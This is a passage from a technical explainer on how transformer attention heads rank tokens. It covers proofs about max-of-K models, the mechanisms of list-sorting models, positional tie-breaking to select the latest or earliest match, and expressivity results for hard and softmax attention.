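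Sub-cubic proofs can't consider every combination of maximum, final token and third number, but they can use the size direction to avoid doing so. In the closely examined model, attending to the correct token typically favours the right answer by at least 7, while a smaller token can favour some wrong answer by about 43 at full attention. Weighting by the smaller token's attention relative to the maximum reduces that 43 to about 13 if the token is 1 below the maximum, 1.1 if it is 3 below, and 0.3 if it is 4 below. So once the other numbers are a few steps below the maximum, their exact values hardly matter, and the proof can assume the worst one for all of them. It counts inputs with closer runners-up as failures, and these make up about 6.9% of all inputs in that model.

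The rest of the loss comes from combining worst cases that can't occur together. For example, one part of a calculation may assume the least favourable final token while another part assumes a different one. Separating each quantity into an average and a deviation before taking the worst case avoids some of this loss. Without that step, the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

Replacing the token-token table with a low-rank version then lowers the guarantee only from 0.702 to 0.675. This is stronger evidence for the size direction than the singular values alone, because the proof covers every input and still has to allow for everything the simplified table leaves out. (The replacement saves no operations with 64 numbers, but the cost of the attention part grows more slowly with the vocabulary.)

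The guarantees also depend on how well the simplification fits a particular model. The ratio of the first singular value to the second is higher when a table is closer to a single pattern. It averages 620, with a standard deviation of 130 between seeds. For one type of proof, an increase of 100 in this ratio goes with a guarantee about two percentage points higher, and the ratio accounts for about 41% of the variation between models.

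### Why small errors compound

The drop to 0.316 in the last row of the table has little to do with how the model behaves. The token-token table is a product of four matrices: the query-side embeddings, the query matrix, the key matrix and the key-side embeddings. Gross and colleagues remove the strongest one or two patterns from each. The remainders look like noise, and their product is the unexplained part of the token-token table.

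In the closely examined model, this unexplained part changes the difference between two keys in the same row by at most 1.85. These figures are from before the division by $\sqrt{32}$, and on that scale one unit of token value is worth about 7, so the actual error is about a quarter of a step. But finding this out requires multiplying the matrices, which is the work a shorter proof is meant to avoid. Cheaper methods give much larger bounds:

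| Method | Largest possible error | In units of token value |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply, then use the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Use the largest singular value of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Add up row differences, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Use the sum of squared entries of each matrix | 2,732 | 390 |

An error of 390 units would allow any order at all, since the numbers span only 63. An error of 14 is less extreme, but the largest number is at least 14 ahead of all the others in only about 39% of possible inputs. This helps explain why the quadratic query-key proof, which uses this kind of bound, guarantees so little.

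The bounds grow because each assumes that the errors line up. For that to happen, the strongest effect of each leftover matrix would have to feed exactly into the strongest effect of the next, through all four. This doesn't happen in the trained model, but no one knows a short argument that it can't. Gross gave Filan a simpler example of the same difficulty. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, but confirming this for a particular collection means taking the dot product of every pair.

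The leftovers aren't purely random either. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftovers' entries with random values of the same distribution, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, about four standard deviations below the real model's 1.85. The real errors are larger for large queries and keys. Gross and colleagues suspect this comes from the training data, in which a large maximum tends to be further ahead of the runner-up, so extra noise there does less harm. The errors are still too small to change the order of most pairs of numbers.

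### Longer lists and later work

Gross and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 604 models, trained on longer lists and in one case on a larger vocabulary. For lists of more than four numbers, they estimated the accuracies by sampling.

| Numbers in the list | Vocabulary | Accuracy | Cubic | Sub-cubic | Low-rank query-key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.999 | 0.953 | 0.702 | 0.675 |
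| 5 | 64 | 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.705 | 0.682 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.999 | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.657 |
| 10 | 128 | 0.997 | 0.882 | 0.622 | 0.594 |
| 20 | 64 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The guarantees mostly weaken as lists get longer, but the low-rank replacement never lowers them by more than three percentage points. A few patterns therefore still summarize the attention scores well with 20 inputs. The cubic proof takes under two minutes even at that length.

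Later work has mostly been about what counts as an explanation of such a model, and has not disputed that the head ranks keys by size. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, estimates the typical size of the error terms instead of assuming the worst case. The resulting estimates are much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proved bounds, but they could be wrong if the noise has structure that nobody has noticed. They also measure something slightly different, the average probability that a model assigns to the correct answer when all the input numbers are distinct. For four numbers drawn from 64 values, requiring distinct numbers excludes about 9% of input sequences, including those with repeated runners-up.

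In the interview with Filan, Gross described taking a different approach. Some projects retrain networks to suppress the noise so that a proof no longer has to bound it, and others build proofs from automatically learned features.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the max-of-K project, has since moved to smaller models with harder tasks. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, all smaller than a max-of-K model. One task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest network that ARC's researchers consider more or less fully understood has 32 parameters, and they failed to fully understand one with 432. Those networks are recurrent, so they read a sequence one step at a time without attention, and the failure is only weak evidence about query-key products. But it suggests that the max-of-K models are easy to explain because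 of their task and design more than their size.

Much of that ease comes from what the models leave out. Without an MLP layer, only the attention head can pick out the largest number, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a model with both would use attention for this. Layer normalisation would rescale each embedding by a different factor, which could change the spacing of the keys or even their order. Larger language models often split long numbers into several tokens, so no single embedding represents the number's size.

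A max-of-K model can use its number embeddings almost entirely to represent size, because its training task depends on nothing else about a number. A general language model uses the same embedding for 31 in a price, a date or a phone number, and predicting the next token may rarely require finding the largest number in the context.

Even in these models, the explanation is more complete for attention than for copying. Gross and colleagues found no comparably short description of how 32 dimensions copy 64 different numbers, and every proof in the table requires multiplying out the full copying table.

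## Attending to the next larger value: list-sorting models

A head that ranks the keys in the same order for every query, as in the max-of-K models, would copy the same number at every step of a sort. To sort a list, the head has to change its ranking based on the number the model has just output.

McDougall (2023), in *Mech Interp Challenge October*, published a small transformer that sorts lists and invited readers to work out how it does so. The solution, in *Mech Interp Challenge November* (2023), is that each number in the sorted half attends to the next larger value in the context and copies it. For the list 7, 5, 12, 3, the steps are:

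| Current token | Larger numbers in the context | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | (attends to the smallest number) | 3 |
| 3 | 7, 5, 12 | 5 |
| 5 | 7, 12 | 7 |
| 7 | 12 | 12 |

In the second row, the context holds 7, 5, 12, 3, the separator and the newly written 3. The head has to score the 5 above the 7 and the 12, and all three above both 3s. It copies the 5, which becomes the next token and therefore the next query. That query uses a different row of the query-key table, where 5 is no longer a candidate.

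None of the numbers already written is larger than the current one, so the head can ignore position. But the numbers must be distinct. Qi and Zhong (2023) point out that if a list contains two 5s, the right answer after the first 5 is another 5, and a head that attends to the next larger value will skip it.

### What one attention layer learns

McDougall's model has one attention layer with two heads and no MLP layer. Urdshals and Urdshals trained models of the same design on lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50. In the query-key table, each row is highest just to the right of the diagonal, where the key is slightly larger than the query, and mostly declines from there. Each head has 48 dimensions, two fewer than an exact step code for 51 numbers needs, so the learned table can only approximate one.

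The approximation is worst when the gap to the next larger number is large. Qi and Zhong trained a one-head sorter on lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 14. In its table, keys above the query generally score higher, with roughly the smaller ones among them scoring highest, but a key six or more above the query scores lower than the query's own number. With ten numbers out of 15, the largest possible gap is 6, and only 9 of the 3,003 possible sets contain one. The model still sorts all of them, although its loss is highest on a list with such a gap.

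McDougall's model makes mistakes on large jumps. Urdshals and Urdshals found the same weakness by dividing the table into regions. Three regions far from the diagonal account for only about 0.9% of the training predictions, and their average losses range from 0.30 to 0.62, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 in the common regions. In one of the three, scores rise as the key gets larger, when they should fall.

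Close numbers cause a different problem. McDougall notes in the solution that when three numbers $x < y < z$ are close together, $x$ often attends more to $z$ than to $y$, yet the model still answers $y$. The copying table corrects the mistake because attending to a number also raises the scores of slightly smaller answers and lowers those of slightly larger ones. As an invented example, suppose 20 gives 45% of its attention to 21 and 55% to 22. Full attention to 21 would add 10 to the score for "21" and subtract 2 from the score for "22". Full attention to 22 would add 10 to the score for "22" and 4 to the score for "21". Weighted by the actual attention, "21" gets 6.7 and "22" gets 4.6.

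So even without an MLP layer, the attention scores don't do all of the ordering. In another of Qi and Zhong's models they do almost none. That model attends in both directions, accepts repeated digits and predicts every position of the sorted list at once, so it has no previous answer to compare with. For most positions, it attends about equally to the digits from 0 to 8, and the copying table gives each possible answer $x$ roughly this score:

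$$f_k(x) = \sum_i \min(0,\, a_i - x) + \left(k + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)x$$

Here $a_i$ are the numbers in the list and $k$ is the output position, counted from 0. For the list 3, 10 and $k = 1$, the correct answer, 10, scores 8, while 9 and 11 each score 7.5. The correct element always scores highest, even when the list contains repeats. A correctly sorted list therefore doesn't show that a model compares numbers in its query-key product.

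If the model has an MLP layer, that layer can correct the attention head's output. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated trained transformers into short programs and removed every part that had little effect on the output. In their program for a sorter with one layer and one head, attention scores are highest for keys slightly above the query, decrease for larger keys, and are nearly equal for keys at or below the query. The head outputs a mix of candidates, mostly the right one, and the MLP layer turns this mix into a single number. If no larger number exists, attention spreads out, and the MLP layer turns the resulting mix into the end-of-list token.

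### How two heads divide the numbers

One attention head is enough to sort fixed-length lists. In *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, Bagiński and Kolly (2023) found the clearest next-larger pattern in one-head models and more complex algorithms in models with more heads. In an earlier post, *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals report that a one-head version of McDougall's model reaches 100% accuracy after about 100 training steps.

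With two heads, the model usually ends up dividing the number range between them. In McDougall's model, one head copies numbers from roughly 28 to 37 and the other copies most of the rest. Urdshals and Urdshals observed that both heads first learn to copy overlapping ranges, which is enough for the model to sort. The heads later divide the numbers into separate blocks, and the loss falls further as they do.

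Urdshals and Urdshals' explanation starts from the slope of the scores, which is how fast they fall as the numbers get larger. If the current number is 10 and the list continues with 12 and 15, the scores of those two candidates differ by the slope times 3. Smaller gaps between list elements therefore require a steeper slope. A head that covers a wide block of numbers has to keep its scores falling across the whole block, while a head with a narrow block can have a steeper slope for the same overall size of weights. Consistent with this, the slope (relative to the size of the weights) times the average gap stayed at about 0.5 while the average gap varied roughly tenfold. Longer lists, which have smaller gaps, also produced more and smaller blocks. However, Urdshals and Urdshals did not test whether changing the slopes directly would make the model handle different gaps.

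The spread of the gaps matters too. Among their two-head models with an average gap of about 5, the outcome depended on the variance:

| Variance of the gaps | What the two heads do |
|---|---|
| 4.9 to 6.8 | One head sorts, the other is almost switched off |
| 7.6 to 10.5 | One head copies, the other suppresses |
| 10.8 to 11.0 | The heads divide the number range |

A suppressing head attends to mostly the same keys as the copying head but lowers the score of whatever it attends to. When Urdshals and Urdshals disabled one, accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose slightly, so the head seems to make correct answers a little more confident.

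The average gap and the variance don't determine the outcome by themselves. Lists of 22 numbers with an average gap of 2.3 and a variance of 2.6 led the heads to divide the range, while lists of ten with nearly the same figures (2.4 and 2.7) led to suppression. The shape of the distribution or the length of the list presumably matters too.

### Two solutions from the same training

With a second layer, a model can divide the sorting work differently. In *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) compared a two-layer sorter's internal vectors with the vectors for each number. After the second attention layer, the vector at a position in the sorted half resembled those for both its own number and the next larger one. The last MLP layer then removed the position's own number.

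Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, found that two-layer sorters don't always use the second attention layer. Their models have one head per layer and no positional encoding, so the first layer's scores depend only on the tokens. They trained on lists of 16 different numbers, changing only the random initial weights between runs. The models reached perfect accuracy at that length. Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer, and the models split into two groups, which they call single-stage and two-stage:

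| | Single-stage | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Lists sorted correctly without the second attention layer | Nearly all | Almost none |
| Keys with over 4% of first-layer attention, lists of 16 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| The same at eight times that length | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Accuracy on much longer lists | Falls | Nearly perfect |

Removing the first attention layer ruined every model.

In a single-stage model, the current number attends most to the next larger value but also to several numbers above it. Sometimes the wrong number gets the most attention, but the answer is still right. Gatmiry and colleagues suspect that the attention layer only assembles a set of candidates and that the MLP layers and the output matrix select one.

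Small differences at the start of training determine which solution a model learns. With 128 possible numbers and equal initial scales for both layers, 26% of models became two-stage. Increasing the second layer's initial scale from 0.010 to 0.013 raised this share to 100%, while increasing the first layer's to 0.012 instead lowered it to 0%. Larger vocabularies made the two-stage solution more likely, and wider embeddings made the single-stage solution more likely. This fits the idea that models use the second layer when one layer can't easily distinguish neighbouring numbers.

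The two layers of a two-stage model partly specialise by the size of the gap between the current number and the next. When the next number is only 1 higher, most two-stage models still predict it without the second attention layer. As the gap grows, the first layer attends more to the separator and to numbers already written, neither of which can be the answer.

Gatmiry and colleagues tested this division in 23 two-stage models trained on lists of 32. They forced one attention layer to attend to a number they chose and counted how often the model then output that number, a method they call hijacking. For the first layer, they changed only the route that bypasses the second attention layer. At a gap of 1, hijacking either layer could work, though success varied widely between models, and on about 20% of inputs either intervention worked on its own. By a gap of 20, hijacking the first layer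 almost never worked, while hijacking the second nearly always did.

However, the specialisation is imperfect. In another test at a gap of 1, accuracy without the second attention layer was near chance when the current number was small and close to perfect only when it was above about 250.

### Ranking inside a window

At ordinary gaps, the first layer of a two-stage model attends most to the correct number about 86% of the time, and the second layer does so about 99.5% of the time. Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the second layer does better because the first has narrowed the search.

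In the first layer, the query contains only the current number. In the second, it can also contain information about what the first layer attended to. Suppose the current number is 250 and the first layer attended to a 270 in the list. The next larger value can't be above 270, since 270 is a candidate. The second layer then only has to rank the keys from 251 to 270 correctly, whereas a full next-larger table has to rank everything above 250 correctly. The order of the second layer's scores outside that range doesn't matter.

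Several measurements support part of this account. The second layer's scores are high for keys between the current number and the number the first layer attended to from the current position. What the first layer attended to from the key's position makes almost no difference to these scores. Gatmiry and colleagues set the current number to 250 and forced the first layer to attend to a series of larger numbers. The second layer's highest-scoring key usually lay between 250 and the forced number, and rose with the forced number until it levelled off at about 300. When they split the first layer's attention among several numbers, the highest-scoring key followed the smallest of them, which is the tightest upper bound.

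So the first layer's choice influences where the second layer attends. The idea that the narrower search explains the 99.5%, or the success on long lists, is still a hypothesis. The pattern also broke down when the forced number was very close to 250, and very small gaps are typical in long lists.

The first MLP layer also contributes to the second attention layer's comparison. In 13 of the 15 two-stage models that Gatmiry and colleagues checked, the second attention layer worked nearly as well when it received only that MLP layer's output. Its queries and keys are therefore not simply number embeddings, and the MLP layer may do part of the comparison before the query-key product.

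### Why consecutive integers defeat one head

Consider an idealised head that gives no weight to numbers up to the query's own and whose scores fall by $\varepsilon$ for each unit above it. If many larger numbers follow at equal gaps of $g$, the next larger value gets a share of about

$$1 - e^{-\varepsilon g}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, that is 99% for a gap of 15 but only 26% for a gap of 1. When the list contains consecutive integers, later layers therefore receive a blend of many candidates, from which it is hard to isolate the right one.

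Training on short lists rarely exposes this weakness. For $K$ different numbers drawn from $N$ values, the average gap is $(N+1)/(K+1)$. With 256 values, it is about 15 for lists of 16, 2 for lists of 128 and exactly 1 for lists of 256. Gaps of 1 are common even in lists of 16, which contain nearly one each on average, but such short lists almost never contain long runs of them.

Gatmiry and colleagues tested such runs. On 32 consecutive integers, single-stage models trained on lists of 32 got 89% of the predictions right, or three to four mistakes per list. Two-stage models made no mistakes. Single-stage models trained on lists of 64 also got every prediction right, because small gaps are much more common at that length. However, training on longer lists reduced the largest gap a model could handle. Two-stage models typically handled larger gaps than single-stage models trained at the same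 length.

Having only one layer doesn't cause the weakness. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, every model in their main comparison was single-stage and generalised to longer lists. One-layer models with two heads also generalised. Even a single head can be enough with different training, since the one-head sorter that Huang and colleagues decompiled generalised beyond its training lengths, which ran up to about 50.

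Awasthi and Gupta improved generalisation to longer lists without changing the number of heads. They multiplied the attention scores by a learned factor times the logarithm of the list length, which counteracts the tendency of attention to spread out over more keys. For models trained on lists of up to 20 items, this raised accuracy on lists of 100 from 0% to 45%.

### Why minimum-finding reverses the pattern

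Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same two-layer design to output only the smallest of 16 numbers. This task is the first step of sorting, and a fixed ranking by size is enough to solve it. Again, some models used the second attention layer and others didn't, but here the single-stage models generalised better to longer lists.

The reversal occurs because the two solutions handle different inputs badly. In minimum-finding, two-stage models fail when many numbers are close to the minimum. Single-stage models handle those lists better but duplicates worse, and the sorting experiment had excluded duplicates. Longer lists contain more numbers near the minimum, so the two-stage models' weakness matters more as length increases. In sorting, longer lists have more small gaps between numbers, which single-stage models handle badly.

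Duplicates are difficult, as in the max-of-K models, because copies of the runner-up add up in the softmax. To outweigh $n$ copies, the minimum's score has to exceed theirs by more than $\log n$. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the second layer helps to produce such gaps, but they have not worked out how, or why the same models fail on crowded lists.

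## Choosing the latest or the earliest match by adding a positional term

When the maximum of a list is 31 and it appears twice, a head that copies the maximum can copy either one. The choice matters when equally good matches lead to different answers. Suppose a program sets x to 3 and, many lines later, sets x to 5. Both assignments match a query about x, but only the later one gives the current value of x. If both keys have the same score, softmax gives them equal weight, and the head copies a blend of 3 and 5.

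A small term that depends only on the key's position can be added to the score to break ties between matching tokens. It has to be large enough to decide between two matches, but small enough that a token that doesn't match can't outscore one that does because of its position.

### Two demands on one score

Let every key that meets the head's content condition score $M$ higher than every key that doesn't, and let the score also rise by $\delta$ with each position:

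$$s_j = M \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{match}_j] + \delta j$$

Here $M$ is the match margin and $\delta$ is the positional slope. A dot product can include the positional term with only one extra coordinate, which holds the position in the key and $\delta$ in the query.

The slope $\delta$ must be large enough to separate neighbouring matches. When two matches are adjacent, the later one gets $e^{\delta}$ times the weight of the earlier one. In the worst case, every token before the latest match also matches, and the latest match gets about $1 - e^{-\delta}$ of the weight. That is 95% for $\delta = 3$ but less than 10% for $\delta = 0.1$.

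The margin has to outweigh the slope, just as the bonus in the step code had to exceed the slope times the range of the numbers. In a context of $n$ tokens, a non-match can come up to $n - 1$ positions after the match and gain $\delta$ at each of them, which gives the condition

$$M > \delta (n-1)$$

These requirements conflict. With $M = 10$ and $\delta = 3$, a non-match four positions after the match outscores it by 2, so the head can only find matches among the last few tokens. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.019 lets a match outscore every later non-match in a 512-token context, but the later of two neighbouring matches then gets only 50.5% of their combined weight.

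### A context of 512 tokens

With 512 tokens and $\delta = 3$, the margin must exceed $3 \times 511 = 1{,}533$. Setting $M = 1{,}536$ gives the scores in the middle column below. The right-hand column has the same margin but a slope of −3, which makes the head choose the earliest match.

| Key | Latest match, slope +3 | Earliest match, slope −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Match at 1 | 1,539 | 1,533 |
| Match at 100 | 1,836 | 1,236 |
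| Match at 101 | 1,839 | 1,233 |
| Match at 512 | 3,072 | 0 |
| Non-match at 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Non-match at 512 | 1,536 | −1,536 |

The hardest case for the latest match is a single match at position 1 and a non-match at position 512, and even then the match scores 3 higher. This margin guarantees the latest match at least 95% of the attention wherever the matches are, because the weights of all other tokens add up to at most $e^{-3} + e^{-6} + e^{-9} + \dots \approx 0.052$ times its weight. If the latest match is at position $j$, the tokens before it contribute at most the first $j - 1$ terms of this series, and the non-matches after it contribute at most the rest.

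A margin of 1,536 is very large compared with the scores in the max-of-K models, which span only about 78 between the smallest number and the largest. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values between 2,048 and 4,096 are 16 apart, so rounding could also erase the difference of 3 between neighbouring matches.

The required margin $M$ is much smaller if matches are never close together. If they are always at least 50 tokens apart, a slope of 0.06 is enough to separate their scores by 3 points. The condition then requires $M$ to exceed about 31. In practice $M$ should be about 37, because with such a gentle slope many non-matches near the end have similar scores, and their weights add up. The required margin therefore depends on the ratio of the context length to the smallest distance between matches.

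The condition on $M$ is the same for the earliest match, but the errors from too small a margin differ. A head meant to select the latest match attends to recent tokens when that match is far back, while a head meant to select the earliest match attends to the opening tokens when the first match appears late in the context.

### Tie-breaking lemmas with an error bound

Yang and colleagues prove how closely a softmax head with a tie-breaking term can imitate hard attention. They start from scores $s_j$ in which the best score, possibly shared by several positions, is at least 1 higher than any other. A number $\gamma \ge 1$ sets how sharp the attention should be. The lemma has three versions:

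| Tie-breaking term | Chooses | New score |
|---|---|---|
| $-1/j$ | Latest match | $\gamma n^2 \left(s_j - \frac{1}{j}\right)$ |
| $+j/(2n)$ | Latest match | $2\gamma n \left(s_j + \frac{j}{2n}\right)$ |
| $-j/(2n)$ | Earliest match | $2\gamma n \left(s_j - \frac{j}{2n}\right)$ |

In each version, the head's output differs from the value at the chosen position by at most $4e^{-\gamma}$ times the largest value in the context. As with table lookup, this bound holds for every context length, because the new scores fall by at least $\gamma$ with each step away from the chosen position in either direction.

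For $\gamma = 3$, the bound is about 0.2. Yang and colleagues use this setting when the values are 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". An MLP layer can then turn everything below 1/4 into 0 and everything above 3/4 into 1, so errors don't build up from layer to layer.

Multiplying out the second version gives $2\gamma n\, s_j + \gamma j$. If matches have $s_j = 1$ and non-matches have $s_j = 0$, this is the earlier formula with $M = 2\gamma n$ and $\delta = \gamma$. For 512 tokens and $\gamma = 3$, the margin is 3,072, twice the margin in the previous example. The factor of two arises because the proof requires a non-match $d$ positions after the chosen match to score $\gamma d$ below it, even after the non-match gains $\gamma d$ from the slope.

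Here is an example with $n = 10$, $\gamma = 3$, matches at positions 4 and 7, and a non-match at position 10:

| Key | With $-1/j$ | With $+j/(2n)$ | With $-j/(2n)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match at 4 | 225 | 72 | 48 |
| Match at 7 | 257 | 81 | 39 |
| Non-match at 10 | −30 | 30 | −30 |
| Chosen | 7 | 7 | 4 |

With the term $+j/(2n)$, the match at position 7 scores 9 points higher than the match at position 4 and gets about 8,100 times its weight. If the matches were at positions 6 and 7, the gap would be only 3 points, and position 6 would get about 5% of the attention. The non-match at position 10 gains more from the positional term than either match does, but it still scores 42 points below the match at position 4.

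The term $-1/j$ suits language models because it depends only on the key's own position, while $j/(2n)$ depends on the final length of the text, which isn't known in advance. A model can compute $1/j$ with a head that attends equally to every token up to position $j$, if the first token carries a 1 and all others carry a 0. The drawback is that $1/j$ flattens as $j$ grows. It changes by only 1/90 between positions 9 and 10, so this version needs a factor of $n^2$ where the others need $n$. The query at position $i$ can use $i^2$ in place of $n^2$, so this factor doesn't require the final length either.

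A head that can find the latest match can also answer questions about everything that has happened since some event. To check that no capital letter has appeared since the last full stop, a head can attend to the latest token that is either a full stop or a capital letter. The check succeeds only if that token is a full stop. Yang and colleagues use this method to compute the "since" operator of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. The same logic can express the rule that induction heads follow, which is to find the latest earlier copy of the current token and output the token that followed it.

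### Why the scores must grow with the context

If the slope stays fixed, the margin $M$ has to grow in proportion to the context length $n$. Changing the shape of the positional term doesn't avoid this. If any function $p(j)$ replaces $\delta j$, and a match must always score at least $c$ higher than a match one position earlier, then $p$ rises by at least $c(n-1)$ over the whole context. For a match at position 1 to beat a non-match at position $n$ by $c$, $M$ must therefore be at least $cn$. Keeping attention on a single best token requires a gap that grows only with $\log n$.

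A trained model's weights are fixed, so if its embeddings are bounded, its attention scores are bounded too. The most attention any one token can receive then shrinks as the context grows.

Yang and colleagues build on a 2020 result by Michael Hahn that extends this to whole transformers. Hahn's result assumes softmax attention, parameters that don't depend on the context length $n$, bounded position embeddings, and layers that can amplify a difference between two inputs by at most a fixed factor. Under these assumptions, changing one input token can change any output by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$. In the example with the variable x, changing the last assignment from 5 to 6 would barely affect the output in a long enough program.

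The lemmas avoid this limit by making the scores grow. One way is to divide all scores in a row by a temperature before the softmax. A temperature of $1/n$ multiplies every score by $n$, and a temperature of $1/i^2$ multiplies it by $i^2$, the larger factor that the $-1/j$ version needs. The other way is to include $n$ or $i^2$ in the position embeddings, so that the query vectors become longer as the context grows. Both have the same effect on the attention weights. Awasthi and Gupta's learned factor for sorting longer lists also lowers the temperature, but only by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the length.

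Yang and colleagues mention but don't use two other ways around Hahn's limit. A model can round intermediate results, or it can use layer normalisation, which can magnify small differences.

### Retrieving the last write to a memory cell

An early use of latest-match attention was to give a transformer memory. In *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) prove that an idealised transformer can carry out any algorithm by showing that it can simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time.

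The transformer produces one output vector for each step of the machine and never stores the whole tape. To retrieve the symbol in a cell, it attends to the last step at which the machine visited that cell and copies the symbol written then. The cell's number is the content to match, and the step is the position.

If $c_j$ is the cell the machine visits at step $j$, the score for reading the cell of the next step, $i + 1$, is

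$$s_{ij} = -\left|\, \varepsilon_i \varepsilon_j \left( c_{i+1} - c_j + \frac{\varepsilon_i \varepsilon_j}{3} \right) \right|, \qquad \varepsilon_k = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

For a matching step, $c_{i+1} - c_j$ is zero, which leaves only the small last term. This term shrinks as $j$ grows, so the latest visit has the score closest to zero. For a step at a different cell, the difference is at least 1 in absolute value. Pérez and colleagues show that matching steps score at least $-\tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon_i^2$ and all others at most $-\tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon_i^2$, so a matching step always scores higher than a non-matching one.

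Suppose the machine has completed step 9 and is about to return to cell 2, which it visited at steps 4 and 8. Step 8 scores about −0.00004 and step 4 about −0.00013. Step 9, when the machine was in cell 3, scores about −0.01. The head attends to step 8 because it has the highest score.

If the machine has never visited the cell, the attention head selects the step that has just ended. That step can't be a real match, because the machine moves at every step and so can't be in the same cell twice in a row. A feed-forward layer can therefore detect this case and output a blank symbol.

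Because of the absolute value, this score isn't a plain query-key product. The construction also relies on hard attention, since the differences between scores become tiny. Near the end of a run of about 500 steps, two visits to the same cell made two steps apart differ in score by about $4 \times 10^{-14}$. *Attention is Turing-Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021), the journal version of the proof, also uses hard attention.

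Strobl and colleagues do the same kind of retrieval with an ordinary dot product. When the content condition is a yes-or-no property, they add $j/(2n)$ to choose the latest match and subtract it to choose the earliest. Matches still score higher than non-matches, because their content scores differ by 1 and the added or subtracted term is always less than 1/2.

To test whether two integers are equal, the construction uses the parabola score, whose smallest gap is only $1/n^2$. The tie-breaking term must be smaller than this gap, so it is $j/(2n^3)$. With 512 tokens, the scores of matches at adjacent positions differ by about $4 \times 10^{-9}$. A softmax head would have to multiply its scores by about 800 million to turn this into a difference of 3.

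### Earliest and latest matches are not equally powerful

Flipping the sign of the slope switches between the earliest and latest match, but the two choices are not symmetric in a model that reads from left to right. *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers that always choose the leftmost match are strictly weaker than those that always choose the rightmost one. The proof covers transformers with hard attention in which every head breaks ties in the same direction. They have no positional encoding, use numbers with a fixed number of bits, and have a causal mask that also stops a position from attending to itself.

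Part of the proof shows how rightmost attention can find the earliest match in two steps. For example, the head might need to find the first 3 in the tokens 7, 3, 9, 3, 5, 4.

| Position | Token | Is it a 3? | Is there an earlier 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | No | No |
| 2 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 9 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | No | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | No | Yes |

The first step searches for the latest 3 before each position and records in the last column whether there is one. In the second step, the head searches for a 3 with no earlier 3. Only position 2 qualifies, so there is no tie to break.

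Leftmost attention can't do everything that rightmost attention can. For example, rightmost attention can read the previous token by treating every earlier token as a match and taking the last one. For leftmost attention to do this, the previous token would have to be the first match for every query. The query at position 2 needs position 1 to match, but then position 1 is also the first match for the query at position 3, which should read position 2.

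This argument assumes that whether a key matches doesn't depend on the query. Jerad and colleagues rely on an earlier result that any such model can be rewritten in this form. They extend the argument to any number of layers by translating the models into temporal logic. Transformers with leftmost attention can express only statements built from "this happened at some earlier point", while those with rightmost attention can also express "since".

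In practice, leftmost attention is enough to check whether certain tokens occur in a given order with anything in between, but not to detect a particular unbroken sequence of tokens or to check brackets nested up to a fixed depth.

The asymmetry comes from the direction of the mask. If each position can attend only to later tokens, leftmost attention becomes the stronger of the two. With either mask direction, the stronger choice is the match nearest to the query. The nearest match changes as the query moves, whereas the farthest one stays the same once the query can attend to it.

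Jerad and colleagues also compare both with softmax attention. They combine their theorem with a 2025 result by Li and Cotterell and conclude that, under the same conditions, softmax transformers are exactly as powerful as those with leftmost attention. This equivalence concerns which sets of token sequences a whole model can recognise. A softmax head without positional information still splits its attention equally between identical tokens rather than attending only to the first match.

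### What positional encodings change

Yang and colleagues show that softmax transformers can imitate hard attention with ties broken in either direction. This doesn't contradict the equivalence, because the two results make different assumptions. Yang and colleagues allow positional encodings together with scores that grow with the context, and their tie-breaking terms depend on both.

To read the previous token, Yang and colleagues add a coordinate to the position embeddings that alternates between −1 and 1. One head uses it to attend to the latest even position, and another to the latest odd position, with each position allowed to attend to itself. At position 8, the first head attends to position 8 and the second to position 7. An MLP layer then keeps the second head's output at even positions and the first head's output at odd positions. The alternating coordinate only distinguishes even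 positions from odd ones, so both heads also need a recency term to choose the latest.

Positional encodings with a fixed number of bits help less. Jerad and colleagues note that these encodings only add facts about individual positions, such as whether a position is even. Pérez and colleagues make a similar point in their first paper, where they note that fixed precision allows only finitely many position codes, so adding them has the same effect as using a larger vocabulary. In a long enough context, two matches must share a code, and a tie-breaking term based on that code can't separate them. A model with a maximum context length can still give every position its own code, so this doesn't rule out finding the latest match in practice.

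For the same reason, the theorem has little direct bearing on most trained language models. Jerad and colleagues suggest that it could help explain why transformers struggle with the flip-flop task, which requires a model to recall the most recently written value. They also suggest that encodings that favour recent tokens, such as ALiBi, may work well partly because they bring softmax attention closer to choosing the latest match. They didn't test either idea, and their proof doesn't cover models with positional encodings.

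## How rotary encodings and other positional schemes favour near or far tokens

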